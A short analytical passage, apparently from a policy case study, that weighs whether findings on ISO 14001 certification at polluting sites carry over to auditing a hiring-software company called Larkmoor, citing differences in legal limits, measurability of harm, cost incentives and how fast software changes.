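Potoski and Prakash's result is harder to apply to Larkmoor, because every site in their study had to obey the same federal pollution law. ISO 14001 may have worked partly by helping managers stay within legal limits. Larkmoor faces no legal limit on its error rate in any of its three markets, so its management system would mostly help it stay within a limit it set itself. The comparison may become closer in the EU once the AI Act's duties apply to hiring software in December 2027.

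Pollution is also easier to measure than most harm from AI. When a site releases less of a toxic chemical, both its managers and its critics can see that it has improved. Larkmoor could reduce wrongful rejections overall while increasing them for one group, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was progress.

The incentives also differ. A factory that wastes less material can save money, so some environmental improvements pay for themselves. Larkmoor would save little by preventing a wrongful rejection, unless employers noticed they were missing good candidates.

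Finally, industrial sites change more slowly than software. A filter that worked at the last audit will probably still work a year later, so a yearly audit is stronger evidence about a factory than about Larkmoor.
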